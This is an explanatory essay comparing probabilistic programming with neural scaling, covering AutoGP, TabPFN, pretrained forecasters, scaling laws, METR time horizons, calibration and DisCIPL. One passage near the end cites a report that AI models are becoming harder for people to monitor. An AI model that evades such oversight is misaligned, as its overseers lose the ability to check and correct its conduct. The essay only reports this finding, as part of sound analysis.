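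TabPFN is awkward for both sides of the argument, because it learns from simulated tables produced by a generative model that people designed. If someone runs the cup program from the first section a million times, about 240,000 runs will show a gap under the cup, and the cup will be resting on the table in about 180,000 of those. A network trained on these runs sees only the camera reading and is penalized for bad probabilities. When the reading shows a gap, its best estimate of the probability that the cup is on the table is 0.75, so it learns the posterior without applying Bayes' rule. TabPFN learns in the same way from a far richer generator, so it approximates Bayesian inference under the generator's assumptions.

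Mansinghka could therefore cite TabPFN as support for building in knowledge through a generative model. Prior Labs call the generator a "synthetic prior", and for version 3.5 they changed it to produce more realistic tables with grouped data and many columns. But they also doubled the network's width, and an advocate of scaling can point out that users get accurate, fairly well-calibrated answers without building or seeing an explicit model. However, a doctor who disagrees with one of TabPFN-3.5's assumptions can't find that assumption among its 220 million parameters and change it.

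### Air traffic before and after the pandemic

In his 2022 talk, Mansinghka showed a program learning from monthly air traffic data as it arrived. Its forecasts began very broad, then settled on a rising trend with a repeating seasonal pattern. When the pandemic grounded flights, the program detected the drop in traffic and made "appropriately uncertain forecasts", while neural forecasters made "very nonsensical errors". He didn't name his system or the neural forecasters, and he gave no figures.

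The system was probably AutoGP. *Sequential Monte Carlo Learning for Time Series Structure Discovery* (Saad, Patton and colleagues, 2023), again with Mansinghka as last author, describes it. AutoGP represents a series with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over possible curves. Its kernel is a formula for how closely the values at any two dates are related. A linear kernel favours straight trends, and a periodic one relates each January to other Januaries. AutoGP can add kernels, multiply them, or switch from one to another at a changepoint. A changepoint would suit the pandemic because the program can keep the old pattern for the years before the crash and assign more uncertainty to what follows.

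AutoGP finds the formula by sequential Monte Carlo. Each guess is a whole formula, and the experiments used 48 guesses. After each batch of data, AutoGP also tries edits to each formula. For example, it can add a seasonal term to a trend without discarding the slope it has already learned. The final forecast is a weighted mixture of the formulas' forecasts, so a user can also ask how likely the series is to have a seasonal pattern. If the formulas with a periodic part have a combined weight of 0.8, the answer is 80%.

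Saad and colleagues tested AutoGP on 1,428 monthly economic series from the M3 collection, forecasting up to 18 months ahead. Its point forecasts were over 14% more accurate than those of the competing methods, and its 95% intervals scored over 6% better. AutoGP took about 35 seconds per series. The two neural competitors, an LSTM and a Temporal Fusion Transformer, took 37 and 415 seconds, and AutoARIMA, an automated version of a classical statistical method, took 13. These results broadly support Mansinghka's claim that his approach was faster and more accurate than neural forecasting.

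However, earlier researchers had already found that statistical methods beat machine learning on these series at every horizon, so beating an LSTM there was relatively easy. AutoGP's lead over the statistical methods is more impressive. Saad and colleagues also reported each method's best result from ten random runs, but a user making a real forecast could not tell which run was best without the future data. M3 dates from 2000, so results on it can't confirm what Mansinghka said about the pandemic.

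Saad and colleagues mentioned in a footnote that ensembles of neural networks could compete with statistical ensembles on M3, but that each type of network had taken between 507 and 3,193 hours to tune. They called this highly impractical for a typical user, which was true in 2023.

### Pretrained forecasters

Developers have since removed that burden by training large networks, such as Chronos, TimesFM and TiRex, on many kinds of series and releasing them for use on new ones. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested the calibration of five such models on six datasets, including blood glucose, shopping and crime. If a model is well calibrated, 10% of outcomes fall below its 10th-percentile forecast, 20% below its 20th, and so on. The pretrained models missed these targets by an average of about five percentage points or less, except on patent data, where every method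 did badly. The pretrained models were better calibrated than ARIMA and N-BEATS, a neural network trained separately for each dataset, and were not consistently overconfident.

Adler and colleagues also point out that the interval score used for AutoGP rewards narrow intervals as well as calibrated ones. AutoGP's 6% lead therefore does not measure calibration alone.

*Foundation or Formula* (2026) compared newer models with AutoARIMA on simulated series. The table shows how often the outcome fell inside each model's 80% prediction interval.

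| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 80% interval |
|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 78.9% |
| AutoARIMA | 79.4% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 81.2% |
| TimesFM-3 | 81.4% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 83.4% |
| TiRex | 84.2% |

All six came close to 80%, but pretraining brought no clear advantage over the classical method. Pretraining also did little for accuracy, since Chronos-2 and AutoARIMA each won ten of the statistically significant comparisons between them. TimesFM-3 was the exception because it avoided the others' occasional large failures. In its worst scenario, Chronos-2's error was 2.75 times that of the best method. Simulated series may favor classical formulas, though. *Chronos-2* (2026) reports significantly better probabilistic forecasts than AutoARIMA's on fev-bench, a broad forecasting benchmark.

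None of these comparisons includes AutoGP. The closest is *Comparative Analysis of Zero-Shot Capability of Time-Series Foundation Models* (2024), which found no clear advantage for a Gaussian process over pretrained networks in forecasting electricity demand. But it tested a plain Gaussian process, without AutoGP's search for the right formula.

On average, then, "very nonsensical errors" is a poor description of today's pretrained forecasters. But Mansinghka's example concerned the months after a sudden break, and a good average over thousands of ordinary forecasts could hide bad forecasts in those months. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) warns that conclusions about calibration can depend on how far ahead the model forecasts and how researchers combine the results. A direct test would give AutoGP and a pretrained model the same series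 with sudden breaks, and count how often outcomes in the following months fall inside each one's forecast intervals.

### Can people read the models?

Accuracy and calibration no longer clearly favour Mansinghka's side, so more of his case rests on auditing. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, disputes this part of the case. It uses a textbook model in which the season affects rain and the use of sprinklers, either of which can make a pavement wet and slippery. The model looks easy to understand mostly because of its labels. If someone replaces "rain" and "sprinkler" with random strings, the calculations stay the same, but the reader can no longer tell what they represent.

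A researcher would have to compare an unlabelled variable with the world to find out what it represents, as researchers do with a neuron that seems to respond to trees. A label can mislead, since a variable named "tree" may not track trees reliably. A commenter adds that if a program learned a model with a billion variables, nobody would have time to name them.

This objection has some force against GenSQL. CrossCat's clusters, unlike the table's columns, have no names, so a user can see which patients are in a cluster but may have to guess what they have in common. The objection has less force against AutoGP, because a periodic kernel produces a repeating pattern regardless of what the kernel is called.

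A commenter who works on probabilistic programming similarly distinguishes understanding a model's structure from having good names for its parts. People design the space of programs that the machine searches, so even a learned program consists of pieces with a known meaning, and language models might help to name the rest. The commenter cites the Unity game engine and Pixar's rendering software as large symbolic models that people can understand and use, even if no single person understands all of either. But people wrote those programs, naming and organising the parts as they went, and the commenter concedes that automatic program-writing was "only in its infancy" at doing the same.

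Another participant expects the advantage to disappear as models grow. A program that learns handwritten characters may be readable, but a model that covers everything from the colour of tires to strategies for solving maths problems might be a billion times more complicated. This participant agrees that neural networks would be even harder to read, but thinks both would be hard enough to read to cause serious trouble.

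AutoGP's formulas are short enough for an analyst to notice an implausible seasonal term and remove it, which nobody can do with the weights of Chronos-2. GenSQL's models are harder to read but can still be inspected, although Huot and colleagues did not test whether users who inspect them catch more mistakes. Neither system is nearly large enough for the objection to be decisive, but a world model for a driverless car might be.

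## Language models and the argument that scale wins

Language models, the networks that learn to predict text and now run chatbots and coding agents, are the hardest case for Mansinghka's critique. Companies built them largely by scaling up neural networks, the method he objects to, and the models have kept improving. Before most of the results were available, people who expect scale to suffice also had a theory of why this would happen.

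### The case for scale

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) drew his evidence from 70 years of AI research. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later, when programs also learned from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep learning then did better with even less built-in knowledge. In each case, Sutton found that built-in knowledge helped at first, but progress then leveled off and a method that could use more computation overtook it. Because computation keeps getting cheaper, this happens sooner than researchers expect. He thinks search and learning are the two methods that can use any amount of computation.

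Gwern Branwen wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) in response to GPT-3, a language model 117 times larger than its predecessor that could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to. Branwen argued that a network first learns whatever shortcut reduces its errors fastest. It can memorise a few thousand sums, but the internet contains far too many to memorise, so the most compact way to predict them all is to do the arithmetic. Over enough different tasks, the same pressure favours general methods of learning. Branwen expected large networks to become "more Bayesian" as a result, and to need fewer examples of each new task because they had absorbed useful priors from earlier ones. On this view, networks will learn the knowledge that Mansinghka wants to program in.

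The leading laboratories now treat much of this as settled. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls pretraining loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws that Branwen's essay relied on. In 2026 he was writing about how companies might slow down safely, and he warned that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, a second stage that trains models to solve problems and write code.

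None of the three wrote in reply to Mansinghka, but he has replied to the bitter lesson.

### True knowledge and lasting knowledge

In his 2024 lecture, Mansinghka said that a system should perform worse if its designers encode false knowledge, but perhaps not if the knowledge is true. He anticipated the objection that all knowledge is false at some level of detail. He argued that Tesla's perception systems fail at a level where common sense is right that "there is a world, and it's got stuff in it", not at the level where quantum physics matters. Ignorance priors then allow for everything common sense leaves out, even objects that teleport.

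This does not fully answer Sutton's point. Much of what the chess researchers encoded was true, but their approach still lost because that knowledge stopped helping as computers got faster. Sutton lists "space" and "objects" among the things researchers should not build in, because he considers their complexity endless. He would build in only the methods for discovering them. The floating clamp in the vision section shows the difficulty. With ten times the computation, 3DP3 could place the clamp more exactly, but it still could not represent leaning.

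A listener at the lecture raised a similar problem when he asked about light and shadow. Mansinghka replied that programmers could add light sources, or an approximation that needs less computation, and that two of his graduate students were debating how far to go. He also said that better models of sensor noise had been one of the field's main advances over about ten years. He described the work as designing such approximations rather than collecting more data or training larger networks. Sutton expects this kind of progress to stall because it depends on researchers' time.

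Mansinghka's better reply is that computers can learn the programs too. AutoGP, his group's forecaster, already finds its own formulas, though it builds them from a handful of parts that people chose. He could also find support in Sutton's examples. The statistical methods that won in speech recognition used hidden Markov models, which are generative models. The vision networks Sutton praised kept convolution, which builds in the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture. So a true and very general assumption about space can stay in use for decades, though perhaps not forever. Branwen cites networks without convolution that became competitive once they had enough data.

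### Can probabilistic inference scale?

Sutton's essay is compatible with probabilistic inference, because sequential Monte Carlo is a form of search. In 2022, Mansinghka claimed that this method can scale as deep learning did. Neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights using noisy estimates from small samples of data. Researchers found that it worked better than exact calculation, could be spread over many processors, and worked better with larger networks. Mansinghka said that sequential Monte Carlo, which also relies on random samples, has the same advantages when the code has no bugs. Google was helping his group test this.

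He conceded that the generic version is "far too random". Suppose a scene contains ten objects, and one guess in 100 puts any given object close enough to its true position. A random guess at the whole scene is then right once in 100¹⁰ tries, which is a one followed by 20 zeros. If the program can place the objects one at a time, it needs only about 1,000 guesses. Mansinghka's group writes programs that look for ways to divide a model like this, solve the pieces and combine the results. He said early measurements suggested that this could be thousands of times more efficient than machine learning, but he did not name the task. The gain also depends on how separate the pieces are, and objects on a cluttered table are not fully separate because they hide and support one another.

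A second limit is that extra guesses cannot correct a faulty model, such as a cup program that doesn't account for a smudged lens, even though they bring the answer closer to the posterior. Extra training, by contrast, can improve both a neural network's model of the world and its calculations. To compete on Sutton's terms, Mansinghka needs both the learning of programs and the inference inside them to scale.

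### The record to late 2026

The evaluation organisation METR measures an AI system's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. According to METR (2026), it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, or grown a little over threefold a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

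These estimates are rough. As of January, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. Its upper bound for one leading model was 2.3 times the central figure. At the current pace, though, an error of that size amounts to only about four months of progress.

Pretraining has accelerated too. In November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Log-perplexity, a measure of loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to each word or piece of a word that actually came next. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times faster. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given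 to the correct next word or piece used to rise by 2% a year and now rises by 17%.

Size explains only part of this record. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from models that reason at length before answering. Ben Lorica, who interviewed Mansinghka in 2016, compares GPT-4o and o3 in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). He reports that the two models had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain due to reinforcement learning.

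The recent acceleration may also have an ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so two years of research and several delayed increases in scale arrived together. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits having little test data.

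This still fits Sutton's lesson, since reinforcement learning and long reasoning are general methods that use computation. It also moves the field slightly towards Mansinghka's position. In August 2024, he complained that neural networks use computation in a fixed pattern, whereas a mind thinks harder when its model fits badly. The following month, OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model. Such models can spend longer on harder problems, but they do so by writing text, without an explicit model of the world.

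### Which complaints the record answers

Neural networks have kept improving despite their brittleness. The evidence is mixed on Mansinghka's narrower claim that the cost of the next level of reliability is unpredictable. Loss helps companies forecast how strong a model will be. But extending OpenAI's 2022 to 2025 trend line would have missed the acceleration of 2026, and Eliezer Yudkowsky noted, in a comment Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A task also counts as within a model's time horizon when the model fails it half the time, a standard that would be useless for a driverless car.

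The complaint about data mostly holds. A language model can learn a task from a few examples, but only after being trained on a large part of the internet. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using each year's public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more compute-efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times more so. The result may not hold for models of commercial size, but it suggests that people's work in collecting and filtering text matters more than the phrase "general methods" implies.

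Branwen answered the objection about efficiency in 2020, writing that it is "easier to make something efficient after it exists than before". Language models already do a day's programming, while Mansinghka's group has yet to reach its goal of using far less computation.

Most of METR's tasks involve software, but Mansinghka was talking mainly about machines with bodies. He told the 2024 audience that failure is much less serious in the digital world and that systems there often don't need to react in real time. An agent can run its code, read the error message and try again, while a car can't undo a collision. The time-horizon record therefore has little bearing on his doubts about vision and driving, and Waymo's safety record is better evidence against him there.

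### Do language models know when they don't know?

Early research gave some support to Branwen's prediction that networks would become more Bayesian. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that GPT-4's confidence closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after the further training that made it an assistant. Pretraining penalises bad probabilities directly, as TabPFN's training does. Later training mostly rewards answers that people or automatic graders prefer, so it can weaken the match between confidence and accuracy.

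*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models on difficult expert questions and asked them how confident they were. The models got most questions wrong while reporting high confidence, with calibration errors above 70%. Phan and colleagues had selected questions that earlier models failed, so the figure overstates their miscalibration on everyday questions. Still, a well-calibrated system should report low confidence on questions it is likely to get wrong.

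Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame hallucination on the way researchers score models. On most tests a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, so a guess with a 20% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average. If a wrong answer lost three points, the same guess would lose 2.2 on average, and answering would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 75% sure. If they are right, Mansinghka's side has identified a real fault but can't assume that all neural networks share it. The networks for tables and time series in the previous section, which developers train to give probabilities, were mostly well calibrated in tests from 2025 and 2026.

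### Checking answers without reading the network

In 2022, Mansinghka demonstrated how people might audit a language model paired with a probabilistic program. A user asked in English which groups of software engineers in a salary survey were most likely to be underpaid, saw the query the language model produced, and asked for a different ordering before running it. Someone who knew the query language could catch a bad translation before trusting the result.

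Mathematical proof is another way to check a language model's work. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs. A separate program checks every step of such a proof and rejects the proof if any step is faulty, so the check does not depend on how Claude found the proof or whether anyone understands Claude's weights.

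This weakens the argument that people must be able to read a system to trust its work, but only where someone can state exactly what the answer must satisfy. A programmer can specify that certain code never reads the wrong part of memory, but nobody can write such an exact test for whether a blurred shape is a cyclist. A proof also shows only that one piece of work is correct, not how the model will behave next. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, from December 2026, reports that overseeing the models themselves is a worsening problem. Mansinghka's complaint about inspection therefore still holds for judgments about the physical world and for the conduct of AI agents.

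### DisCIPL: a large model that programs small ones

Mansinghka's group has also applied its methods to language models. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaMPPL, a programming library in which a language model supplies the random choices and a program sets conditions that the text must meet. A person had to write each program. *Self-Steering Language Models* (Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues, including Mansinghka, 2025) introduced DisCIPL, a system in which a large language model writes the programs instead.

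One of their tasks is to write a sentence of exactly 18 words in which the fourth is "Glasgow", the eighth "in" and the eleventh "and". The large model, GPT-4o, writes a program, and copies of a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, carry it out. Each copy starts its own sentence. After three words, the program inserts "Glasgow" and multiplies the draft's weight by the probability the small model assigned to that word. Suppose this probability is 0.02 after "The students at" and 0.00001 after "The big brown". The first draft then has 2,000 times the weight of the second, so sequential Monte Carlo copies the first and drops the second. The program repeats this at the other two fixed words and stops at the eighteenth. Every surviving sentence meets these requirements, and those that read more naturally tend to have higher weights.

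If the program crashes, GPT-4o receives the error message and tries again. It also writes a separate test of whether the finished text meets the request. Grand and colleagues found that these tests closely matched the correct ones. The puzzles included an eight-line poem with eight words per line, a shopping list with a budget, a grant abstract with banned words and a travel itinerary. The table shows how often each system's answer met all the requirements.

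| System | Sentences | Paragraphs | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B alone | 4% | 60% | 8% |
| GPT-4o alone | 24% | 87% | 25% |
| DisCIPL | 81% | 88% | 42% |
| o1 | 95% | 99% | 82% |

The sentence results are the best evidence for Mansinghka's approach. GPT-4o could describe how to meet the requirements much more reliably than it could meet them itself, and a small model following its program easily outperformed it. But o1, which simply reasons for longer, did better than DisCIPL on all three sets. DisCIPL's sentences were also less fluent. Another language model rated their fluency at 5.7 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.7 for o1's and 9.1 for GPT-4o's.

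The program matters as much as the inference. When asked only to include three given words in a sentence, GPT-4o succeeded 96% of the time and DisCIPL 53%. The programs GPT-4o wrote for DisCIPL tended to compare drafts after every word, and they discarded drafts containing the required words because the small model assigned them low probability. Programs written by experts raised DisCIPL's overall score on sentences from 81% to 94%.

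DisCIPL's clearest advantage over o1 is price. MIT EECS's *Enabling small language models to solve complex reasoning tasks* reports that DisCIPL cost 80.2% less and its reasoning was 40.1% shorter. DisCIPL is right less often, but if the same saving applied to each set of tasks, its cost per valid answer would still be about 77% lower on sentences and 61% lower on puzzles. The article is too generous when it describes DisCIPL's coherence on the Glasgow task as similar to o1's, and when it says DisCIPL "performed well against o1" on real-world tasks, where DisCIPL scored 42% on the puzzles and o1 scored 82%.

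The comparison is also out of date because OpenAI has since moved on from GPT-4o and o1 to GPT-6.2, so the 80.2% saving may not hold against current models. DisCIPL also isn't an alternative to scaling, because it needed a large network to write its programs. A stronger planner might write better programs, which would let Mansinghka's method benefit from scaling, but a stronger model might also gain less from the method.

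Mansinghka also co-authored *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same technique to steer models as they write Python programs, database queries and descriptions of molecules. These must follow rules that are stricter and more useful than a word count. Small open models steered this way outperformed models more than eight times their size.
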